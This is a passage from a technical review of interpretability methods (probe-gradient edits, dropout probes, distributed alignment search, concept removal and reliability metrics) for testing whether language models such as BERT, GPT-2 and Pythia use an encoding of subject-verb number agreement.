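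This design has an advantage over removal because general damage would not make a model better at agreement. But the experimenter has to supply the correct answer for every sentence, so the edit tests the encoding and doesn't offer a way to build a better model. The evidence is also limited. On the 41 natural sentences, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, which is only three more correct answers (35 instead of 32). The edit also gave 18 more correct answers on 369 nonsense sentences, but those sentences are variants of the same 41. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect on verb prediction very large, which seems too strong for a gain of this size.

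### Choosing between two parses

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied gradient edits to BERT. They targeted grammatical structure and used verb number to measure the effect. Their main test sentences were ambiguous, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The verb should be "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause, and "were" if the woman saw that the boy and the dog were both falling. Both nouns are singular in all 243 sentences, so only the structure can make the subject plural.

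They used two kinds of probe to predict a sentence's parse tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. A depth probe predicts how many links separate each word from the top of the tree, and a distance probe predicts how many links separate each pair of words. They trained linear, two-layer and three-layer versions of both on 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with hand-checked parse trees.

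For each sentence, they made two edited copies of BERT's hidden states, one for each parse. They stopped editing once the probe's loss had gone 5,000 steps without improving, though waiting only 50 steps gave similar results. They then compared the probability BERT gave to words that fit the plural parse, such as "were", with the probability it gave to "was" and "is".

In the 24-layer BERT-large, the distance probes worked, and the three-layer probe worked best. Editing toward the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural words at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, it raised that probability more than editing toward the singular parse did. A second set of sentences gave similar results. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", editing toward one parse favoured adverbs like "suddenly", while editing toward the other favoured nouns and pronouns like "she".

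The depth probes had no consistent effect on BERT's choices, even when the probes had extra layers. All the probes failed on a second BERT that had been trained further to answer questions. In that model, the choice of layer affected the answer more than the choice of parse did. Yet the probes recovered syntax well from both models, and the question-answering model's edited states gave the intended parse trees. Tucker and colleagues concluded, with some caution, that this model might not use syntax. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also notes that the effects were not robust across models or probes.

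Comparing the two edits is a good control because both disturb the same states, and general damage should affect them similarly. A difference between them may still come from a shortcut. Plural verbs often follow nouns joined by "and", so a probe trained on ordinary text could use a verb's number as a clue to the structure. An edit toward the plural parse might then change number without first changing the structure. Training only on past-tense sentences, as Ravfogel and colleagues did, would reduce this risk.

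The success of the three-layer probes also bears on the old worry that complex probes memorise their labels. Memorisation can raise a probe's accuracy, but there is no reason it should help an edit push BERT toward the right verb. Intervening therefore helps check whether a complex probe has only memorised its labels, which accuracy alone cannot show.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, also found that the effect of editing depends on the probe in the left-to-right models GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL. They tried three probes for incomplete parses, and only edits made with one, a multi-layer network, changed the models' predictions as expected. At layer 2 of GPT-2, these edits made some continuations about eight times as likely, although Eisape and colleagues describe their effects as small in absolute terms.

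### When the probe and the model read different copies

Editing a state along a probe's gradient can leave a second copy of the information unchanged, just as deleting one probe direction can. Suppose a state stores number twice, as (1, 1) for singular and (−1, −1) for plural. A probe with weights (0, 2) and a probe with weights (1, 1) give the same outputs on these states, so they are equally accurate. The first probe's gradient, however, is zero for the first value, so an edit toward plural changes only the second value and might move (1, 1) to (1, −1). The probe then classifies the state as plural, but if the model uses the first value, it still predicts "is".

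In *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), Tucker, Eisape and colleagues proposed redundant storage of syntax as an explanation for the earlier failures. To test for it in BERT, they split the model's 768-value states at layer 4 into two halves and estimated how much information each half contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the original BERT, the halves contained 2.2 and 2.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the whole state contained 2.7. If the halves contained entirely separate information, the whole should have contained about 4.8. In the question-answering model, one half alone contained as much as the whole, within the precision of the estimate.

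These figures are estimates from a trained network, and they concern depth, not grammatical number. They also do not show that BERT keeps two separate copies for separate purposes, since a single direction spread over all 768 values would also be readable from either half. Either way, a probe might rely on some of the values and ignore others that the model uses.

Newer evidence suggests that this mismatch can be severe. In the study of true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, Tiwari and colleagues ranked features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features that only the probe relied on shifted the probe's output almost five times as much as deleting the same number of shared features, but changed far fewer of the model's answers. A gradient edit follows whatever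 the probe is sensitive to, so much of the edit could change features that only the probe relies on. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by following the gradient of the model's own verb preference instead of a probe's.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) adds signal along a feature's direction instead of deleting the feature, because deleting one of several redundant features leaves the others in place. Like a strong reversal, adding signal can work if the model combines the redundant features. It would not help in the example above, where the model never uses the value that the probe's gradient changes.

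### Dropout probes

Tucker and colleagues (2022) address this problem by training the probe with dropout, which sets a random share of its input values to zero at each training step. In the example, a probe with weights (0, 2) cannot detect number when dropout zeroes the second value, whereas a probe with weights (1, 1) can still use whichever value remains. Training therefore favours weights on both copies, and an edit along the gradient changes both, moving the hidden state from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). The experimenter turns dropout off after training, before making the edit.

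Editing along the difference between the singular and plural means would change both copies of the number information without dropout. Redundancy within a hidden state is therefore mainly a problem for methods that rely on trained probes. Neither dropout nor the mean difference changes copies in the hidden states of other words.

The 2022 study used three-layer probes on the 12-layer BERT and on three versions with further training. One answers questions, and the other two judge whether one sentence follows from another (inference). The results were as follows:

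| Model | Probe | Effect without dropout | Effect with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | Distance | As predicted | Larger |
| Original BERT | Depth | Little or none | Much larger, as predicted |
| Question answering | Distance | At most 2% at layer 2 | About 20% at layer 2 |
| Question answering | Depth | Noisy | Larger and steadier |
| Inference (both versions) | Distance | Under 1% | Under 1% |

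The percentages are shifts in the probability of the predicted answer. For question answering, they come from items like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?"

Two of the null results from 2021 now look like failures of the probe. BERT responds to edits of depth, and a question-answering BERT responds to edits of syntax. The second correction is less direct, because the 2021 study used a different question-answering model and did not test it on the type of question that produced the 20% shift. On the two question types that both studies used, the effects were smaller, though still larger with dropout than without it. Training the probes for longer also accounted for some of the improvement.

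Dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting parse trees, so greater accuracy does not explain their better edits. Eisape and colleagues also found that dropout improved their edits, and they trained separate probes for decoding hidden states and for editing them. This is another reason not to choose a probe for an intervention by its accuracy.

However, making an edit stronger can worsen performance. In one test, the question-answering model had to use agreement to find the answer, as in "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Editing its states toward the correct parse improved its answers, and dropout usually increased the gain. But performance declined with the highest dropout rates and the lowest target losses. Tucker and colleagues suspect these edits produced states unlike any the model normally processes.

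### How to read a null result

The edits still had no effect on the inference models, but this is weak evidence that the models don't use syntax. On the ambiguous sentences, both models always predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, with or without an edit. On a second test, one model was already 99% accurate, so edits toward the correct parse could hardly raise its accuracy. The other model's result is more informative because it made the same prediction every time and scored 50%, so it had plenty of room to improve but didn't.

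An edit at one layer can fail because later layers restore the original value. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT on move sequences from the board game Othello and used nonlinear probes to read the board from its hidden states. When they changed one disc in the state at a single layer, the next layer restored the original disc, because it could still use information from earlier, unedited moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one upward. The model's predicted legal moves then had an average of 0.12 errors per position relative to the edited board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed.

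In practice, a null result should count against the use of a property only if the experiment passes these checks:

1. The model succeeds at the task before the edit, and the edit has room to change its answer.
2. A second probe, trained separately and with dropout, also reads the new value from the edited state. If it still reads the old value, the edit missed a copy.
3. Probes on later layers and other words find that the model has not recovered the old value.

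Success with the same method on another model suggests that the code works, but it cannot replace these checks. In 2021, Tucker and colleagues trusted their null result for question answering partly because the method had worked on the original BERT, but the later study found an effect in a similar model. If an experiment passes all three checks and the verb still does not change, the model probably does not need the property at that position and layer, though it may still use the property elsewhere.

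Hao and Linzen's null result for sentences with redundant cues does not yet meet this standard, because their edit may have left the old number readable at the embedded verb. A dropout probe trained on embedded verbs could test this, and a gradient edit using that probe might then change whatever the first edit missed.

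## Learning the subspace from the model's own behaviour

A probe learns from number labels, so the experimenter still has to check whether the model uses the direction the probe finds. Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes this check part of the training. It searches for directions along which copying values from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the model choose "are". This avoids the case where a probe reads one copy of the information while the model uses another. But DAS training rewards any swap that changes the verb, so it may find one that works through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

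### Swapping part of a hidden state

An interchange intervention needs two sentences, a base and a source. While the model processes the base sentence, the experimenter replaces part of its hidden state with the same part from the source sentence. For example, the base could be "The author near the senators" and the source "The authors near the senators". If the swapped part encodes the subject's number and the model uses it, the predicted verb should change from "is" to "are".

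Early versions swapped individual neurons, which can fail when information is spread over several of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the inputs (1, 1) give 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron's value from the second case into the first should act like changing the first input to 1, but the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping, the answer changes to "true".

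DAS therefore swaps coordinates along directions that it learns:

h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

The k rows of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. R h gives the k coordinates of a hidden state, and Rᵀ turns the differences between coordinates back into a full-length vector. With the single direction b = (0.6, 0.8), the base state (3, 1) has a coordinate of 2.6 and a source state (1, 0.5) has a coordinate of 1. The swap gives

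h′ = (3, 1) + (1 − 2.6) × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28)

The new state has the source's coordinate along b and is otherwise the same as the base. Because the new coordinate comes from a real sentence, there is no strength α to choose, and singular and plural need not lie on opposite sides of zero. The combined state can still be one that no real sentence produces, so the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe remain possible.

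### Training and testing the directions

To train R, the experimenter chooses a layer and a word position, starts with random directions and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model on the source sentence and store its hidden state.
2. Run the model on the base sentence, swap the coordinates and let the model finish.
3. Compute the loss, −log p(source verb), which is low if the model now gives the source's verb a high probability.
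4. Adjust R to lower the loss, keeping its rows perpendicular and the model's weights frozen.

In the general form of the method, the experimenter writes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this a "what-then-where" strategy. For agreement, the algorithm only has to store the subject's number and choose the matching verb. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network produces the same output as the algorithm.

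The choice of sentence pairs determines what a high score means. If the two sentences differ only in the subject's number, swapping the whole hidden state could also change the verb, so the test doesn't penalise a subspace that contains much more than number. It therefore helps to include source sentences that should leave the verb unchanged. For example, with "The author near the senators" as the base, swapping from "The pilot near the senators" or "The author near the senator" should still give "is".

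The experimenter also has to choose k, the number of dimensions in the subspace. If the subspace is too small, it may miss part of the encoding. A larger one copies more of the source state, possibly including information unrelated to number, and at full size the swap replaces the whole hidden state. A sensible choice is the smallest k beyond which accuracy on new sentences stops improving. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this manual search with a trainable mask that determines how many dimensions to swap. Cho and colleagues used DAS to limit the dimensions behind answer correctness to at most five. One dimension may be enough for number, even if the model stores number in two places.

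A large subspace can score well without encoding the variable of interest, if it contains the information needed to compute that variable. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model trained to judge whether replacing one word with another, such as "taxi" with "car", preserves the truth of a sentence. DAS found a subspace that appeared to encode the relation between the two words, with an accuracy of 100%. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, which showed that it contained the words' identities rather than their relation. Similarly, a number subspace at the subject could contain the identity of the noun "authors", from which later layers compute that it is plural.

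Testing on new sentences helps catch directions that work only for the training vocabulary. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that overfitting was a concern when they trained DAS on a small number of names, so they tested their directions with different names, objects, places and sentence templates. A similar test for agreement would use new nouns and constructions.

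### How DAS compares on agreement

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares seven ways of choosing a direction in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Every direction is tested with the same one-dimensional swap, so differences in the results come from the choice of direction. Four methods use labels or target verbs: DAS, a linear probe, the mean difference, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts the mean difference for how the values vary together. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction of greatest variation, and k-means takes the line between the centres of two clusters formed without labels. The seventh direction is random.

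Three of the tasks test subject-verb number. For each task, Arora and colleagues generated 200 training pairs and used each pair in both directions, which gave 400 examples. They did the same with 50 new pairs for testing. No test sentence appeared in the training data, but the templates reuse words, so the test sentences mainly test new combinations of words rather than new nouns.

For a singular base and a plural source, they measured the effect of a swap as

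log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

where p is a probability before the swap and p′ is one after it. A score of 0 means no effect. If "is" starts out nine times as likely as "are" and ends up nine times less likely, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. But a fall from 99 to 1 in favour of "is" to even odds scores 4.6, although the model has not come to prefer "are". The score therefore measures how far the preference moved and not how often the verb flipped. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the word position with the largest average effect, then averaged over layers.

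These are the results for two of the models. The last column comes from swapping the whole hidden state.

| Model | Sentence start | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | The guard that hated the manager | 6.62 | 5.23 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| Pythia-1b | The guard that the customers hated | 5.30 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 4.44 |
| Pythia-1b | The guard behind the managers | 5.81 | 4.78 | 3.86 | 4.91 |
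| Pythia-6.9b | The guard that hated the manager | 5.23 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 4.68 |
| Pythia-6.9b | The guard that the customers hated | 5.82 | 6.16 | 4.31 | 5.55 |
| Pythia-6.9b | The guard behind the managers | 4.93 | 4.16 | 3.44 | 4.56 |

DAS usually scores highest, followed by the probe and then the mean difference, but the probe beats DAS on one task in the largest model. In Pythia-1b, LDA scores between 0.82 and 1.40. PCA and k-means score about 0.4, so number is evidently not the main way these hidden states vary. LDA's weakness fits the earlier finding that a good direction for reading number can be a poor one for changing it. It may also be partly due to noise, because 400 examples are too few to estimate how 2,048 values vary together.

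The probes did well partly because Arora and colleagues tuned them for their effect on the model, and a strong penalty on large weights worked best. With balanced labels, increasing this penalty turns the probe's direction toward the mean difference, so the directions of the most effective probes fall between that of an ordinary probe and the mean difference.

The comparison with the whole state is the best evidence here for a linear encoding of number. Swapping one coordinate along the probe's direction has 91 to 111% of the effect of replacing all 2,048 or more values. Using the mean difference instead, which requires no training, has 75 to 84% of the effect. Number labels alone are therefore enough to find most of the number information the model uses at these positions.

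DAS has a 5 to 20% larger effect than the whole-state swap, which is suspicious. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject's number, so the whole-state swap already transfers everything at that position that depends on number. The extra effect must come from something other than faithfully transferring number.

### The control with arbitrary labels

DAS is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the model's output, so Arora and colleagues tested how large an effect it could produce when there was no encoding to find. They kept the sentences but replaced the two verbs with "dog" and "give", then trained DAS so that a swap would change the model's preference between these words. They subtracted the effect in this control from the effect on the real verbs.

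In Pythia-1b, the subtraction lowers the DAS scores on the three agreement tasks by 1.1 to 2.5 points, to between 3.94 and 4.74, and raises the probe's scores to between 6.26 and 6.97. The probe scores higher than DAS on all three tasks in all nine models.

A rise after subtraction means that the effect in the control was negative, probably because of the words chosen for the control. "Give" is a plural verb form, so changing the subject's number should change how likely it is compared with "dog". If the control pairs "give" with singular subjects, this effect counts as negative, and subtracting it raises the score. The whole-state swap also gains 1.4 to 1.8 points, although it involves no training that could cause such a rise. Part of the probe's lead is therefore an artefact, and words unrelated to number would make a fairer control. But the fall in the DAS scores still shows that the method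 can produce the effects it is trained to produce.

Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not control a small network, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-value input, because a large random network has many directions to search. A language model's hidden states have hundreds or thousands of values, so an untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline.

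### Changing the verb through an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues describe a more specific way that DAS can give misleading results. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is −1 for plural and 1 for singular, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is 0 in every sentence, but a positive value would make the later layers produce "is". Swapping the whole state from a singular source into a plural base changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The second coordinate is still 0, so the verb doesn't change.

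Now swap only along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The base has a coordinate of −1/√2 and the source has 1/√2, so the difference is √2:

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model chooses "is". The direction combines what Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected coordinate, which tracks number but doesn't affect the model's choice, with a dormant one, which can affect the choice but doesn't track number. New test sentences wouldn't expose the problem, because the swap works for every pair of singular and plural states.

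Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. In a text such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. In one part of the mechanism, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal to heads in layers 9 to 11 for whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find this signal in two places after the first set of heads. One was the hidden state, and the other was the 3,072 neurons inside layer 8's feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

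Each result below is the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that the swap removed. A figure above 100% means that the model preferred the other name on average after the swap, and a negative figure means that its preference for the correct name grew.

| What they swapped | Neurons in the block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
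| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

For the neurons, the connected part is what remains after removing the directions that don't affect the block's output. The block compresses 3,072 neuron values into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect anything later. For the hidden state, Makelov and colleagues used the directions that three later attention heads read.

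Swapping all the neurons in the block did not push the model toward the wrong name, but swapping along one direction removed almost half of its preference for the right one. In the hidden state, the three main swaps had similar effects. The DAS direction in the hidden state had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the later heads were most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

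Makelov and colleagues expect such false positives in any feed-forward block that lies between two parts of a model exchanging information. The block's input contains the information, so its neurons correlate with it, and its output can influence later parts that use the information. The block doesn't have to do anything useful, since they found an effective direction even after replacing its weights with random numbers. For agreement, this means that DAS could flip the verb through neurons in a layer that merely lies between the parts of the model that pass number from the subject to the verb.

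### Why DAS can exceed a whole-state swap

A simplified calculation connects this problem to the surplus in *CausalGym*. Suppose the later layers are linear, so that adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the verb preference by g·v. Let d be the source state minus the base state, and θ the angle between d and g. Swapping the whole state changes the preference by ‖d‖‖g‖cos θ. Swapping along a direction a of length 1 changes it by

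(a·d)(a·g)

The first factor is how much the two sentences differ along a, and the second is how strongly the later layers respond to it. The product is greatest when a lies halfway between d and g, where it equals

‖d‖‖g‖(1 + cos θ)/2

The effect of swapping along the best single direction is never smaller than the effect of swapping the whole state. At 60 degrees, the whole state achieves 0.5 of the maximum effect and the best single direction achieves 0.75. At 90 degrees, they achieve 0 and 0.5, as in the two-coordinate example. A direction trained to change the verb will therefore tend to tilt from d toward g, and the effect of swapping along it will overstate how much the model relies on the information there.

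The mean difference uses only d, whereas the method proposed by Khorasani and colleagues uses only g, the gradient of the verb preference. At the last layer, this gradient is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is", so it is the same for every sentence. Editing along it could change the verb even in a model that did not encode the subject's number. The method is therefore a good way to control the verb, but it provides weaker evidence about what the model encodes.

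### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. There is no reason for the directions in which the data vary to match the directions that later layers respond to. In their view, a direction that combines the two is a real feature of the network, and ordinary swaps of whole neurons can combine them too.

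Wu and colleagues also argue that the test based on the connected part can reject a correct direction. Their example is a small network from Makelov and colleagues with three neurons, which hold (x, 0, x) for an input x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, and replacing its value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5 changes the output from 1 to 5. The connected part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

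That figure depends on using a vector of length less than 1, which doesn't fully replace the coordinate. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would make the loss even larger. But the rescaled swap changes the neurons from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect, so the correct direction passes. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because it has the same connected part after rescaling. The example therefore shows that the test can accept a bad direction. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between good and bad directions in this network artificial, because rotating the neurons' coordinates reverses their roles.

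The other objection is that the evidence is weak. In GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, the DAS direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find anything, and contrast it with accuracies of around 85% in *Interpretability at Scale*. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component that consistently removes half of the preference matters. The objection is also weaker against their second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, where DAS directions in GPT-2 XL's neurons did change the answer, but swapping the connected part alone, or all the neurons, did not.

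Whether "illusion" is the right word matters little when testing if a model uses an encoding of number. If replacing all the activity in a block leaves the verb unchanged, the model is not relying on that block for the subject's number in those sentences, even if changing a single direction inside it can change the verb. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two signals that cancel out, but its total contribution would still be zero.

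Four checks follow for an agreement experiment:

- Train DAS on the hidden state between layers, which every update at that position passes through, and not on neurons inside a block.
- Swap the whole state at the same position. If this has little effect, a strong effect from one direction is not evidence that the model uses number there.
- Compare the DAS direction with the mean difference. If only DAS works, find out which later components respond to it.
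- Repeat the training with arbitrary target words and on an untrained model.

The agreement results in *CausalGym* do reasonably well on these checks. The swaps use hidden states, whole-state swaps have large effects, and directions found without access to the model's output achieve most of the same effect. The surplus of up to 20% makes the exact DAS scores less trustworthy, but it casts little doubt on whether the models use a linear encoding of number.

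### Why the map has to be linear

Geiger and colleagues note that DAS could use any differentiable, invertible transformation in place of a rotation, and Grant and colleagues define the method in this more general form. The experimenter transforms the hidden state, swaps some of the transformed values and reverses the transformation. This general form could find encodings that no flat subspace captures.

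Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the test is almost meaningless if the transformation is unrestricted. Such a transformation can align almost any model with any algorithm, so a perfect score is very weak evidence of how the model works.

For example, suppose a model has memorised the right verb for each of four sentences and has no general encoding of number. Two of its hidden states lead to "is" and two lead to "are". An unrestricted transformation can match each "is" state with an arbitrary "are" state, giving the two members of a pair opposite values for "number" and the same value for "everything else". Swapping "number" then always moves the model to the other member of the pair and flips the verb, so the score is 100% even though the transformation created the number variable.

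A linear swap can't rearrange states in this way, because it can only move them along the same few directions, by amounts that depend only on their coordinates along those directions. It can work on new nouns only if the model has arranged singular and plural states consistently. Linearity therefore helps make the experiment a real test, but controls are still needed because even linear DAS can produce effects with arbitrary words.

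If no linear swap changes the verb, the model may still use a non-linear encoding. Finding it would require replacing the linear restriction with some other limit on the transformation. For example, the search could allow only simple curves and require them to work better on unseen nouns than the same procedure does in an untrained model. There is little reason to do this for the ordinary agreement sentences in *CausalGym*, because subtracting two averages already gives a direction with at least three quarters of the effect of swapping the whole state.

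## Checking that only number has changed

Experimenters need to examine the edited hidden states as well as the verb. An edit may change more than number even when it flips the verb, and it may fail to flip the verb because it missed some of the number information.

### How a probe picks up other properties

A probe will use a property that correlates with number if this improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use the other property even when number alone gives 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest states. A logistic probe comes to resemble these if it trains long enough on groups it can separate.

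Suppose the first value of a hidden state encodes number, and the second encodes which verb the model will choose, positive for "walk" and negative for "go". The singular states are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the plural states are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first value alone separates the groups, with the nearest states 1 away from the boundary. A probe that weights both values equally also separates them, but its nearest states are 1.41 away, so training favours it. The second value helps because it has the same sign as the first in the two states closest to the original boundary. It is uncorrelated with number across all four states, so balancing the data does not stop the probe from using it.

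Projecting this probe's direction out of another singular state, (3, 1), gives (1, −1). The second value has changed sign, so the model chooses "go" instead of "walk". An experimenter might conclude that the model uses number to choose between these verbs, although only the second value affects the choice. A second round of INLP on the four training states would remove the only remaining direction and delete both properties. Mean projection would avoid the problem here, because the group means differ only in the first value.

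Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use a particular property. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". Every training sentence had the same value for this property, so the classifier had no reason to rely on it. Kumar and colleagues then removed negation with INLP and kept the classifier frozen. Removing only negation would have left accuracy unchanged, but accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy under the same condition.

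Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and INLP was meant to remove information about sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on length. Changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%, more than before the removal.

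These results are a serious objection to amnesic probing, which takes a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model used the property. They are less damaging to the work on grammatical number, where the most obvious correlate, the number of a noun between the subject and the verb, is fairly weak. Canby and colleagues counted the nouns in prepositional phrases just before the verb in a large sample of the Wikipedia sentences. About 83% of the sentences had no such noun, and in the rest it was plural in about 29% of sentences with plural subjects and 14% of those with singular ones. The wrong-position projectors in Lasri and colleagues' study did no harm, so general corruption is also an unlikely explanation for their results.

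Kumar and colleagues propose a score for how much a classifier relies on a correlated property:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

For a number probe, A would be its accuracy on sentences with attractors, where the two nouns don't match in number as they usually do. A* would be the accuracy on the same sentences of a clean probe, trained only on data in which the nearby noun's number never varies. If the ordinary probe scores 72% and the clean one 96%, ψ is 0.25. A score near 0 means that the probe relies little on the nearby noun. An experimenter can calculate ψ before editing any hidden states, and can easily replace a bad probe.

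### Separating number from its correlates

Correlated properties can also make a successful removal look like a failure. In an invented example from Guerner and colleagues, the singular "goes" makes up 70% of the verbs and the plural "walk" the other 30%, so learning a verb's number provides 0.88 bits of information. If an experimenter removes the coordinate for number and nothing else, a new probe can still recover all 0.88 bits by recognising the verb, and the removal appears to have done nothing. The probe fails only if the experimenter also removes the choice of verb.

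Guerner and colleagues avoid this by breaking the correlation before they measure anything. They split each hidden state into its component in the number subspace (the number part) and a remainder. They then combine each remainder with number parts from randomly chosen states and calculate the model's next-word probabilities. In the example, remainders for the verbs "walk" and "go" both get a singular number part 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time. The remainder therefore no longer predicts the verb's number, and the correct removal gets a perfect score.

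They use these recombined states to define four criteria, each a ratio that should ideally be 1. Below, C is the number of the next verb, X is the next word, h∥ is the number part and h⊥ is the remainder. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The subscript q marks values from recombined states.

| Criterion | Requirement | Ratio |
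|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder has no information about number | 1 − I_q(C; h⊥) / I(C; h) |
| Encapsulation | The number part has all the information about number | I_q(C; h∥) / I(C; h) |
| Stability | The remainder keeps all other information about the next word | I_q(X; h⊥ given C) / I(X; h given C) |
| Containment | The number part has no other information about the next word | 1 − I_q(X; h∥ given C) / I(X; h given C) |

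Guerner and colleagues found one direction with LEACE in each of three models. The latest version of their study, from March 2025, gives these results:

| Model and property | Erasure | Encapsulation | Stability | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, English verb number | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2, English verb number | 0.76 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| French GPT-2, grammatical gender | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

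Removing a single direction eliminated about three quarters of the information about English verb number and left other information about the next word almost intact. But the direction by itself contains only a little over half of the number information. In Llama 2 it also contains 22% of the other information about the next word, so an edit along it could affect the choice of word as well as its ending. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether correlations had misled LEACE or whether the models encode some number information non-linearly.

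Guerner and colleagues also tried to control which verb form the models preferred. They kept each sentence's remainder and replaced its number part with number parts from states of the desired number. Both English models then preferred the desired verb form nearly as often as they had preferred the correct one before the edit. The same method failed for French gender, where the model preferred the desired form less often than it had preferred the correct form when the gender part was only removed. They attribute this failure to the French model, which is smaller than GPT-2 large and had less training data. This is plausible because smaller English GPT-2 models also did worse on number, but confirming it would require a better French model.

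In the English results, a direction with a substantial share of the information about number was enough to control a verb. As Guerner and colleagues point out, this shows that control does not require finding the exact direction that encodes number.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for reversals and gradient edits as well as removals. They trained separate validation probes, which have no part in the edit, and applied them to the hidden state before and after it. One probe predicts the subject's number, and the other predicts the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb.

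Completeness is how close the first probe's output comes to the intended result. For a reversal, this is simply the probability p that the probe gives to the new number. A removal should leave the probe undecided, so its completeness is

1 − 2|p(singular) − 0.5|

Selectivity is how little the other probe's output changes. If q is the probability that the nearby noun is plural, selectivity is

1 − |q_after − q_before| / max(q_before, 1 − q_before)

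The denominator is the largest change that could have occurred. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose that after a reversal, the number probe gives the new number a probability of 0.9, and q has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Completeness is 0.9, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75, and reliability, their harmonic mean, is 0.82. An edit that does nothing may have a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, in which case its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

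Canby and colleagues edited BERT's masked-verb position in the Wikipedia sentences. They trained the validation probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, but left the natural correlation in the data for the edits, since most experimenters would have to work with it. The validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun. Each method has a setting for its strength, and these are the final-layer results at the setting with the highest reliability:

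| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient, one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient, several methods combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient, many small steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
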